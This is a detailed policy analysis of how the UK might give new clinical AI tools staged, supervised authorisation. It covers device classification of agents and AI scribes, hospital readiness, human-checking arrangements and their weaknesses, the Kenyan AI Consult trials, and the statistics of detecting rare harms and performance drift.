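Whether an AI agent is legally a medical device depends on who makes the clinical decision. One of the MHRA's examples of a device is an agent that listens to a consultation, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without asking a clinician. By the same logic, an agent that only finds a slot for a scan the doctor has already ordered is probably administrative. Renewing a prescription is closer to the first case, because somebody has to decide that the patient should stay on the drug. If the agent makes that decision, it is probably a device, but if it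 prepares the request for a GP to approve, its status is less clear.

The risk class is even less clear. The MHRA does not give one for its test-ordering agent. An agent that chooses tests arguably does part of a clinician's diagnostic work, which would put it in Class IIa. An agent that renews prescriptions without diagnosing anything might fall into Class I by default, and its manufacturer could then declare it compliant without an outside check. If so, reforming the classification rules is more urgent for this product than staged authorisation.

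Agents are otherwise good candidates for staging, because a regulator can give them more independence in steps. A clinician might first approve every renewal and later only the unusual ones. However, the first stage would produce no evidence of what happens when the agent acts alone, because a clinician would be approving every renewal.

### Drawing the line too widely or too narrowly

A wide definition of "new" would delay some low-risk products that save staff time. It could also weaken supervision of the risky ones, because only a limited number of hospitals can run a provisional stage well. If every new model had to go through it, those hospitals would have to divide their staff between the second X-ray reader and the prescribing agent.

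techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, is mainly worried about a wide line. It asked for a fast track for low-risk AI and a full route for higher-risk AI, and wanted the MHRA to avoid bringing "shadow or general" AI under device law by accident. In techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), it argued that a framework with identical requirements for a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm would be neither proportionate nor coherent. That is surely right, but it is an argument for lighter rules for scribes, and doesn't show that device law should leave them out altogether.

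ABHI was more concerned about scribes because they influence clinical records, decisions and legal risk. Some companies had cautiously treated their scribes as higher-risk devices, then had to bid against products marketed with similar claims but less oversight. ABHI wanted a "Borderlines Manual" with worked examples, based on a product's purpose, closeness to clinical decisions, autonomy and likely effect on patients. ABHI proposed these criteria for deciding what is a device, but they would also be a sensible start for defining "new".

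A narrow line risks leaving out products already in wide use. NHS England says the NHS increasingly uses AI scribes. Suppose a scribe omits an important detail from one summary in 500, and doctors catch nine out of ten of these omissions. A group of practices with 10,000 consultations a week would still file two faulty records a week, and device law would not require the manufacturer to report any of them.

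Doctors' objections are mainly about this kind of error. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a scribe makes a judgement whenever it decides what is important enough to include in a summary. If the summary then informs a diagnosis, the college sees little difference from decision support. It also expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on clinicians and NHS trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that patient advocates were dismayed too, partly because the MHRA's approach relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

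The Commission concluded that regulation needs to be more proportionate, according to HTN. Few people on either side would object to that, but the two sides would still disagree about what it means for AI scribes.

The narrow line looks acceptable for scribes only if someone else monitors them. After the AI Airlock's second phase, the MHRA stressed that developers and the organisations using AI share responsibility for safety, whether or not a product is a device. The Royal College of Physicians wants continued oversight of scribes, proper evaluation of their benefits and systems for detecting harm. NHS trusts could write much of that into their contracts now, and techUK accepts that trusts remain free to buy only scribes with device status.

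## Where a provisional system could be used, and who would supervise it

The government has accepted staged authorisation in principle, but has so far promised only to explore how it might work in NHS settings (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). NHS settings such as teaching hospitals and rural GP surgeries differ greatly in how well they could cope with an unproven model. The Commission's main criterion for choosing between them is AI readiness. The Commission has given much less public detail about who would check the model's work.

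### AI readiness and accreditation

The minutes of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare define an AI-ready healthcare provider as one that can show it has the systems, digital infrastructure, governance, risk framework and capabilities needed to deploy AI safely and effectively.

A hospital with excellent radiologists could still fail to meet all the routine requirements for using the X-ray reader. Images have to get from every scanner to the software, and the answers have to reach the radiologist's screen in time to be useful. Someone has to know which version is running, and someone needs the authority to switch it off.

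In March 2026, members discussed a tiered accreditation scheme in which the providers that were most ready would offer AI systems to their patients first. The minutes don't give the number of tiers or the requirements for each. One possible version would limit the bottom tier to fully authorised products, let the middle tier adopt new models once the first results are in, and let the top tier use them from the first day. Members thought that providers would need incentives to move up the tiers and a risk framework proportionate to what they were taking on. They also didn't want to delay everything by searching for a single perfect scheme, and preferred to concentrate on the AI systems that matter most to patients.

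The trade magazine HSJ reported a stricter idea in *Trusts could face 'AI readiness' test*, under which NHS trusts would have to pass a test before using any AI. A trust that failed might have to switch off certified products it had used for years, whereas a trust without accreditation for early access would carry on as now.

In HTN's account, the final report keeps the readiness condition for providers in a staged pathway and includes a toolkit for everyone else, but it has no general test or tiers.

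The Department of Health and Social Care and the health departments of the other UK nations would develop the toolkit and tailor it to specific medical products. Tailoring matters because a hospital that is ready for an X-ray reader may not be ready for an agent that renews prescriptions. Providers would share their methods and risk controls, and in return could consult a repository of what others had tried. They would use the toolkit and repository to assess their own readiness and decide what controls and governance they need.

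The government could build on the AI Readiness Assurance Framework and accompanying checklist that an NHS project has already produced. The team refined the framework in workshops with professionals and the public, then set out to validate both documents through a national survey and interviews with health and social care providers.

Self-assessment can help a hospital find its weak points, but it is a poor way to decide which hospitals get a new model first, because a hospital that wants the model has a reason to rate itself generously. The maker of a Class I device has a similar incentive when it assesses its own evidence. Few providers would be in the provisional stage, so an outside check on them would be cheap. The MHRA would need help with this check because it regulates products and does not inspect hospitals.

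In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has launched a certification for the use of AI. Its leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that they designed it to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. A standard that flexible can probably show that an organisation governs AI sensibly for its size, but is less likely to show that a three-doctor clinic could spot a fault in a model that few others have used.

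### Dividing the work by contract

The Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. In a hypothetical contract for the X-ray reader, the company might promise to announce every version change and to warn all its customers when one of them finds a fault. The hospital might promise that a radiologist will read every image and that staff will report missed tumours within a week. According to HTN, the Commission hopes that clearer contracts will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

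Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* makes a similar point more sharply. It says that the biggest danger is poorly defined responsibility, and that sharing responsibility is not a problem in itself. If a system's accuracy declined gradually, for example, the company might assume that the hospital would notice because it has the patients, while the hospital might assume that the company would notice because it has the data from every site.

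However, a contract binds only the two parties that sign it. If radiologists at one hospital stop reading every image, the company could threaten to withdraw the software, but withdrawing it would lose the company a customer and some of the evidence it needs for full authorisation. Any control that patients' safety depends on should therefore also be a condition of the authorisation, so that the regulator can enforce it. The contract can then set out who does the work and who pays.

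### Will the best hospitals get everything first?

If readiness decides who gets new models, hospitals with modern equipment and spare specialists will tend to get them before other hospitals. This seems to fit poorly with the report's foreword, on the MHRA website, in which the Commission's chairs ask readers to view every recommendation in light of the aim of narrowing inequality. The Health Foundation's workshops with 78 members of the public produced a similar principle, that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

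One reply is that early access also carries risk. Patients at the first hospitals are exposed to faults that nobody has found yet, so if the model turns out badly, patients elsewhere were better off without it. This reply is good for models that fail, but when a model works well, patients elsewhere miss its benefits while they wait. If the X-ray reader finds one extra cancer in every 2,000 images, a hospital that takes 100 images a day forgoes about 18 earlier diagnoses for each year it waits.

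A six-month wait between the first hospitals and the rest is probably acceptable if it allows faults to be found. But a hospital that isn't ready this year may still not be ready in five years, and the inequality would then be lasting. The incentives the members call for would help only if they included money, since the prospect of a higher tier doesn't help a hospital buy computers it can't afford.

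The other reply is to deliberately include some early sites that usually get new technology last, and to pay for their preparation. A well-equipped hospital could also supervise the model for a smaller neighbour. Such remote supervision is fairly realistic for X-rays, since hospitals in England already share images through regional networks, but much harder for anything that needs a supervisor at the bedside. Choosing sites this way would cost more than starting with volunteers, but would also test the model in ordinary hospitals.

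### Whether the NHS has the staff

Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a member of the Commission, said in the MHRA's press release that the "real test" will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI at the scale now needed.

Recent experience gives her reason to worry. Ramsay and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England*, followed a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 NHS trusts. Contracts took four to ten months longer to agree than planned. By June 2025, a year and a half after the contracts should have been in place, 23 of the trusts were still not using the software on patients. The reasons included busy staff and old, mismatched IT systems. These products were already certified, so the trusts struggled to install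 them even without the extra work of supervising an unproven model.

The radiologists best placed to supervise the X-ray reader are also in short supply. The Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census for 2024 put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 29%, and forecast 39% by 2029. If a radiologist spends an extra 30 seconds on each X-ray comparing the software's answer with their own and recording any disagreement, 100 X-rays a day would add about 300 hours of work a year. A hospital could probably find that time for one product, but five would take up most of a full-time consultant's hours.

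A defender of staging can answer that the provisional stage needs only a few hospitals at first, and that the company could pay for the extra staff time. Health Innovation Network wants standard national guidance so that NHS bodies can monitor AI consistently, which would save each hospital from inventing its own method. The Royal College of Radiologists plans a national lecture series on AI for all doctors.

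That is a reasonable answer for the provisional stage, but Dixon was talking about scale. Five funded, hand-picked hospitals can supervise a model closely. Once it is fully authorised, the extra supervision presumably ends, just as it reaches the hospitals least able to monitor it themselves. The capacity problem is therefore probably worse after the provisional stage than during it.

### Four ways to supervise a model

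Neither the press release nor HTN's summary specifies what the Commission's proposed close supervision or extra risk controls would involve, so the four arrangements below are illustrations, ordered from least to most independence for the AI.

In **silent running**, the software analyses every X-ray, but the radiologists do not see its answers. Staff later compare its answers with the radiologists' reports and with what happened to the patients. This catches technical failures, such as images from one scanner that the software can't process, and shows whether the software remains accurate on the hospital's own patients. Because nobody acts on the output, a bad model does no direct harm. But silent running can't show how radiologists would react to the software, including whether they would trust it too much.

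Running the software silently also creates an ethical problem. If it flags a tumour that the radiologist missed, and nobody compares their findings for six months, the patient goes untreated even though the hospital had a warning. The hospital would want somebody to review serious disagreements within days, but then the software would be influencing care and would no longer really be silent.

**Approval of every output** means that a clinician must accept or change each answer before it has any effect. This works well for mistakes that the clinician can see from the same information, such as a flag on a harmless old scar. It is poor at catching omissions, because a doctor reading an AI scribe's summary may not remember a symptom it left out. It is also weak where the clinician cannot independently judge the answer, such as a model's estimate of a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack.

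In **selective review**, clinicians check only a random sample of outputs or only the cases that the software marks as doubtful. A random sample catches common faults but is poor at finding rare ones. If a hospital rechecks 5% of its 100 daily X-rays and the software wrongly clears one patient in 2,000, it can expect to find about one such mistake a year. Checking only the marked cases focuses effort on the doubtful outputs but misses every error the software doesn't mark. The obvious remedy is to check all the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

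There is good evidence that less human checking can be safe if it is focused on the right cases. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomised more than 105,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. Usually one radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women diagnosed between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse. At least one radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial isn't evidence that most images can safely go unread.

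**Independent action within limits** means the AI acts without anyone checking the individual case, but only inside a boundary. An agent might renew prescriptions for a listed set of drugs at an unchanged dose and pass everything else to a GP. This is plausible for the NHS, because in 2025 NICE conditionally recommended DERM, software that assesses images of suspicious skin lesions and can clear some patients without a specialist's review. Staff discover a mistake only if it leaves a trace, such as a patient who comes back ill or a pharmacist who queries a dose. The boundary is therefore the main safeguard, and it is safer to enforce it with ordinary software outside the model, which the model cannot override.

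The Commission came closest to choosing among such arrangements when it discussed agents. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* relays an HSJ report on the minutes of one meeting, at which members proposed that agents should show they are capable over time before taking on more complex work. Oversight would mirror the assessment of healthcare professionals, just as junior doctors do simple procedures alone long before difficult ones. In a Utah pilot, physicians similarly review an agent's early prescription renewals before it can act alone.

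It's less safe to assume that competence at one task carries over to another for an AI agent than for a junior doctor. A junior doctor who can take out an appendix has probably also learned something about when to call for help, but an agent that handles 5,000 renewals of blood pressure tablets perfectly may still mishandle lithium, which needs regular blood tests. Each new task would therefore need its own evidence. One easy way to get it is to have the agent record what it would do before the GP decides, so that staff can compare the two decisions without letting the agent act.

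### Limits on patients, tasks and numbers

Whichever arrangement a hospital uses, it can reduce the possible harm by restricting where the model works. The specific limits here are again illustrations.

A hospital might use the X-ray reader only for adults, and only to look for lung cancer. Leaving out children protects them from a model trained mostly on adults, but it also means that the provisional stage produces no evidence about how well the model works for children. Any later permission should therefore exclude them until someone has tested it on them. The same applies to adults whom the hospital leaves out for convenience, such as people who can't stand up for a standard X-ray, who are often the sickest patients.

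Capping the number of patients limits the harm from mistakes that take a long time to surface. In the earlier example of five hospitals and a reader that wrongly clears one patient in 2,000, the hospitals would reach a cap of 10,000 patients in 20 days. By then the reader would have missed about five cancers, instead of around 45 in six months. The cap works only if the hospitals pause when they reach it and either wait for the results or have a second radiologist reread the images.

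They also need to agree in advance when to stop early. Some events should stop the software at once, such as results attached to the wrong patient. For missed cancers, a threshold is more sensible, because even a good model will miss some. For example, a rule might stop the reader if it misses three or more cancers in its first 2,000 X-rays, when the company has promised no more than one on average. A reader that performs exactly as promised would still break this rule about 8% of the time by chance, and one that misses four times as many cancers as promised would pass about 24% of the time. A stricter rule would catch more bad models but also stop more good ones, and no threshold avoids this trade-off with so few patients.

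Someone also has to be willing to apply the rule. If the software has done well and a hospital has moved its radiologists to other work, the hospital will find it hard to stop using it, whatever the contract requires. Hospitals would be wise to keep enough staff during the provisional stage to read every X-ray without the software.

### Whether human checking works

Most of these safeguards rely on a clinician noticing when the AI is wrong. Patients and the public repeatedly told the Commission that they want human oversight, but two recent studies suggest that it is a weaker protection than it sounds.

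*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on every case. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

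The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the lost benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. It also used written cases, whereas a doctor on a ward can go back and examine the patient again. The AI was wrong in one case in two, far more often than any hospital would tolerate. Such frequent errors might have made the doctors unusually suspicious, but a doctor who sees one error a month might be even less prepared for it. Still, these doctors had more training in AI than most doctors will ever get, and it did not protect them. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) lists stronger training among the possible benefits for professionals. Such training seems worth having, but it would be a mistake to rely on it.

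The other study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), examined what happens to clinicians' own skills. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights polyps during a colonoscopy, and their doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

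It would be startlingly fast for doctors' detection rate to fall by a fifth in three months, and the result calls for caution. The study compared colonoscopies before and after the software was introduced, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is also below the original rate. Either the software was helping doctors whose skills had already declined, or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI. A study of four centres in one country can't establish which explanation is right.

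If even part of the effect is real, it is a particular problem for staged authorisation. The human check would be strongest in the first week and weaker by the last, when the regulator decides whether to widen permission. The staff who would take over if the software stopped would also be out of practice.

The number of mistakes that get through depends heavily on how well the clinician checks. If a model makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, a clinician who catches nine in ten lets 20 through, while one who catches half lets 100 through. A contract or audit form would not show this difference between two hospitals, because a clinician would have approved every output at both.

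This is close to the warning from ai@cam, Neil Lawrence's programme at Cambridge, that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial form of governance. The programme also argues that when an agent takes over the points at which people would normally exercise judgement, the organisation builds up "agentic debt". A GP who approves an agent's prescription renewals might consider each one carefully in the first month but approve them with little thought by the sixth. After two years, nobody at the practice may remember why a particular patient is on the drug, and somebody will eventually have to work it out again.

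ai@cam's remedy is to protect human judgement deliberately, through policies, requirements for evidence and boundaries on what AI may do. Somebody has to keep meaningful authority over the decision, which is more than a name on the form.

Clinicians make mistakes too, and if a model is more accurate than its supervisor, some of the supervisor's corrections will be wrong. If a model made 100 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, and a doctor fixed 60 of them but changed 80 correct answers to wrong ones, the total would rise to 120. This problem will grow as models improve. It is a reason to measure what the human check adds, but not to drop the check in the provisional stage, when a model's accuracy in ordinary care is still unknown.

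Better design could make the check more effective. The Commission recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on applying human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, when they develop, design and test AI devices. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). In the press release, Lawrence asked for honesty about the uncertainties in these systems so that clinicians can tell when to question an output. If an AI tool flags an image as blurred and its own answer as doubtful, the radiologist knows to check that image more closely, but this helps only if the tool doesn't flag too many images.

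Hospitals could also borrow a method from airport security, where the scanner sometimes shows staff a fake weapon to see whether they notice. A hospital could add old X-rays, each paired with an answer known to be wrong, to the radiologist's list and count how many errors the radiologist catches. These test cases would be kept clearly separate from real patients' records. Regular sessions without the software would help preserve radiologists' skills and show early if they were fading.

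The most direct protection against automation bias is probably for the radiologist to record an opinion before seeing the software's answer. This keeps the two judgements independent and leaves a record of every disagreement. But reading the image first takes as long as reading it without AI, so a hospital that bought the software to save radiologists' time would save none until the provisional stage ended.

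## What evidence would be gathered during supervised use

The Commission wants the provisional stage to produce enough real-world evidence, meaning evidence from ordinary care, to support full authorisation. For example, when a radiologist corrects the X-ray-reading software to protect a patient, the hospital can also gather evidence about the software by recording the disagreement and later finding out which reading was right.

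### What the Commission asked for

According to HTN's account of the report, the Commission wants more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report worsening performance and emerging risks, better information sharing, and an improved Yellow Card scheme. These recommendations cover AI-enabled medical devices in general, so they would presumably apply to provisional ones too. The Commission also wants regulation to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. HTN's account gives no minimum number of patients or list of measurements for the provisional stage.

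Staff are unlikely to report a gradual loss of accuracy as an incident, but regular performance reports would show it, provided that somebody had measured accuracy. A company seeking full authorisation has little reason to volunteer bad news, but it would have to submit a report that was due every month.

Robinson quotes a recommendation that surveillance should be proportionate to a device's risks, benefits and "related uncertainty". Of these, uncertainty matters most for a new model. Two AI tools for reading X-rays may look equally risky on paper, but the one that has been in use for five years needs less surveillance.

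HTN doesn't describe the changes to the Yellow Card scheme, but the call for evidence suggests some of its problems. Healthcare professionals told the MHRA that staff under-report safety incidents of all kinds, partly because they are too busy. Respondents also wanted guidance on what to report and a national system that could spot patterns across hospitals. In December 2025, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed giving staff better feedback on the incidents they report, according to its minutes. That could help a good deal, since people who never hear what happened to a report are less likely to write another.

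Even a much better Yellow Card scheme could not measure how often a tool fails, because it collects reports and does not count uses. Ten reports from one hospital might mean that the software is bad or that the staff are conscientious about reporting. The scheme is useful for discovering unexpected kinds of fault, but measuring how common they are requires systematic records.

### What each kind of evidence can show

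The obvious measurement is accuracy against a confirmed diagnosis. If the AI reader flags a possible tumour, a CT scan or biopsy usually confirms it or rules it out within weeks. But nobody orders a biopsy for a patient whom both the reader and the radiologist have cleared, so the hospital learns of a cancer they both missed only when the patient is diagnosed later. Early results therefore overstate the reader's accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, the reader flags 90 of them and the radiologist spots four of the other ten. After a month the hospital knows of 94 cancers, and the reader appears to have found 96% of them. The figure falls to 90% once the remaining six patients are diagnosed.

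**Harms and near misses** show what the errors lead to. Near misses, which are errors that somebody stops before they hurt the patient, are more common than harms, so they reveal problems sooner. One public body told the MHRA that manufacturers should analyse the root causes of near misses. But a radiologist who corrects a mistake in five seconds will rarely fill in a form about it. It would be better for the software to log every case where the radiologist's final report differs from its own answer.

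Such a log would also show how often radiologists override the AI reader. This rate is easy to collect and available the same day, but hard to interpret by itself. If radiologists reject only 1% of the reader's answers, the reader may be excellent, or the radiologists may have stopped checking. The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to tell which is true.

Patients care most about outcomes, such as whether they start treatment earlier and live longer, but these take a long time to appear and depend on many things besides the software. Workload is easier to measure, but staff do extra checks during the provisional stage, so the figures can't show how much time the software would save later.

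All these measurements can hide **differences between groups of patients**. An AI reader that finds 96% of cancers in most patients but only 76% in a group making up 5% of them still finds 95% overall. Hospitals would have to record the make of scanner and patient characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity alongside the results.

Linking the software's answers to later diagnoses requires access to patients' records. Some respondents to the call for evidence worried that surveillance would give companies inappropriate access to confidential data. Hospitals could address this by doing the matching themselves and sending companies only the totals.

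### Comparing care with and without the tool

An AI that reads scans can be accurate without improving care, for instance if it finds only the cancers that radiologists would have found anyway. Finding out whether it improves care requires comparing care with and without it.

The quickest and cheapest way is a before-and-after study, in which a hospital compares the six months before it introduced the reader with the six months after, mostly from records it already keeps. But other things change as well. The hospital may have bought a new scanner or hired two radiologists, or the second period may have included a bad flu season. Hospitals also tend to buy software after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The Polish colonoscopy study had this weakness.

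A staggered rollout deals with much of this. If 20 hospitals are going to get the reader, four of them, chosen by lot, could start every two months. Until the last four start, eight months after the first, researchers can compare hospitals that have the reader with hospitals still waiting for it, so a flu season affects both groups. Staggering makes the study slower but adds only moderately to the cost, because the hospitals were going to install the software anyway. With few hospitals, one unusual site can still distort the result, and the company may have updated the product before the last group starts.

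This design seems to suit staged authorisation, which widens use in steps. However, the Commission wants the hospitals most ready for AI to go first, and if readiness decides the order, the comparison is no longer fair. A reasonable compromise is to select hospitals that are all ready enough and then draw lots for the order.

Randomised trials provide the most trustworthy evidence of cause and effect because they assign the tool to patients or clinicians at random, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. Trials also cost the most, because researchers usually have to obtain consent, follow patients up and pay independent experts to judge the results. But they don't have to be slow. For the X-ray reader, the software could show its answer for a random half of the images and run silently on the rest. Radiologists might carry habits from one half to the other, which would make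 the tool's effect harder to measure. Randomising radiologists instead of images reduces that problem but requires more radiologists. A trial can also be too small to detect rare harms, and its result applies to the version it tested.

### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool belonging to Penda Health, has been tested in two such comparisons in ordinary care. Penda is a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one. AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge.

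*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool at 15 of the clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians at each clinic to receive the alerts. For the others, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. They compared 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians with alerts and 18,990 visits to the 49 without. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians received alerts.

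The main analysis started on 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. Those with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. These numbers imply that the panel still found a treatment error in roughly half of the visits with the tool.

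The study did not show that patients felt better when their clinicians had the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of these patients said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the alerts. Reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. In three of the seven cases, the tool had given a warning that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and acted on it. One of these three patients was an infant who died early in the study, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. In another three of the seven cases, the tool failed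 to suggest a safer course.

These results have several limitations. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The panel rated the notes without seeing the patients, and since the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may be better documentation of much the same care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Penda had also used electronic records since 2017 and had a strong quality programme, so the Commission would call it AI-ready.

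A smaller finding in the study gives reason for caution about relying on patients' opinions. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if Penda had given them inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if it had given them only appropriate ones (12.3%). Presumably some wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got it.

A second, larger comparison tested what happened to patients and began four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, is a co-author. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and called them after three and 14 days. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had used the tool, then judged which patients had suffered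 a treatment failure. Failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The clinicians in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This is the adjusted estimate, as the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

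The trial was big enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was a large improvement to expect from a program that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A smaller benefit could still be worthwhile. The model cost four cents per patient, so preventing one failure in every 1,000 patients would cost $40 in model fees.

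The panel also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and again found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. It judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts and ignored 23%. The experts found no link between the tool and any of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial, but the researchers warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

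Together, the two studies support the conclusion that AI Consult improves what clinicians write down and plan, but nobody yet knows whether it makes patients healthier. If staged authorisation had covered the tool, the first study alone might have looked like a strong case for wider use. Publication was also slow. Enrolment ended in July 2025, but the journal did not accept the paper until June 2026, and the researchers expect newer models to do better than the one they tested.

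### What 3,000 cases can show

Rare events would cause the same difficulty in almost any provisional stage. In an invented example, a supervised triage tool sorts chest X-rays from 3,000 cases by how likely they are to show cancer, and no patient comes to serious harm.

Even if no serious harm were seen in 3,000 cases, the true rate of harm might not be zero. A tool that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of harming none in 3,000 cases. When no harm is seen, statisticians therefore put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3 divided by the number of cases, which here is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, if 150 hospitals each used the tool on 100 patients a day, there would be 15 serious harms a day.

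The upper limit is much higher for smaller groups. If 5% of the patients belong to a particular ethnic minority, the tool has read only 150 of their X-rays. Even if none of them was seriously harmed, the upper limit is 3/150, or 2%, which is 20 times the limit for all patients.

Penda's early testing had this problem. Before the two studies, its staff checked the advice that a previous version of AI Consult had given on 99 visits and found nothing harmful. By the same arithmetic, that rules out only rates of harmful advice above about 3%. The later panel's figure of 4% doesn't contradict the check, because it applies to a different version and only to red alerts.

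Measuring how many cancers the tool catches (its sensitivity) is harder still, because only patients with cancer count. If 1% of the 3,000 patients have it, the estimate is based on just 30 people. If the tool finds 28 of them, its measured sensitivity is 93%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 78%, which would be very poor, to 99%, which would be excellent.

To estimate a sensitivity near 95% to within 2.5 percentage points, the hospitals would need about 290 patients with cancer. The standard formula is

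$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.025^2} \approx 290$$

At one cancer per 100 patients, that means 29,000 X-rays. A single hospital reading 100 a day would need nearly ten months. Five hospitals would need about two months, plus perhaps another six for missed tumours to be discovered. Even with pooled data, then, a provisional stage of less than eight months could not give a precise answer for this tool. A tool for a common condition would need far fewer cases, and one whose mistakes show up the next day would not need a long wait.

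Equally precise results for the group making up 5% of patients would require 580,000 cases. Five hospitals would need more than three years to read that many, while 50 hospitals would need about four months. The regulator would want evidence about the group before allowing 50 hospitals to use the tool, but only 50 hospitals could produce that evidence quickly. The best solution is probably to choose some early hospitals that treat many patients from the group, and to collect a few hundred old X-rays of its members with confirmed cancer. These X-rays can show whether the tool finds the tumours, though not how staff behave.

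Pooling results works only if the hospitals use the same version of the tool and agree on what counts as a missed cancer. It can also hide poor performance at one hospital. If the tool finds 97% of cancers at each of four hospitals and 87% at the fifth, the average is 95% when each hospital has the same number of cancers. With 290 cancers split evenly, the fifth hospital would have 58, and finding 50 of them would give a plausible range of about 75% to 94% for the tool's detection rate there. That would be just enough to suggest a problem, provided someone analysed each hospital's results separately.

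### Noticing when performance slips

All these calculations assume that the tool's accuracy stays the same while the evidence builds up. But accuracy can drift even if nobody changes the model, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, its mix of patients changes, or staff start using the tool for cases they used to leave out. Respondents to the call for evidence repeatedly asked for monitoring for drift. The third phase of the AI Airlock will focus on surveillance after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

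Drift usually appears first as a change in the tool's output, before anyone knows whether its answers are right. Suppose the invented triage tool normally marks 240 of 3,000 X-rays a month (8%) as urgent. Chance will usually move that number by less than 30, so a month with 300 deserves an investigation, which the hospital can start straight away. The cause may be something other than a fault in the tool, such as an outbreak of pneumonia.

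Hospitals could also run the same few hundred old X-rays through the tool every month. If the answers change, somebody has altered the software, perhaps without telling the hospital. This check can't detect a change in the patients or scanners, because the images stay the same.

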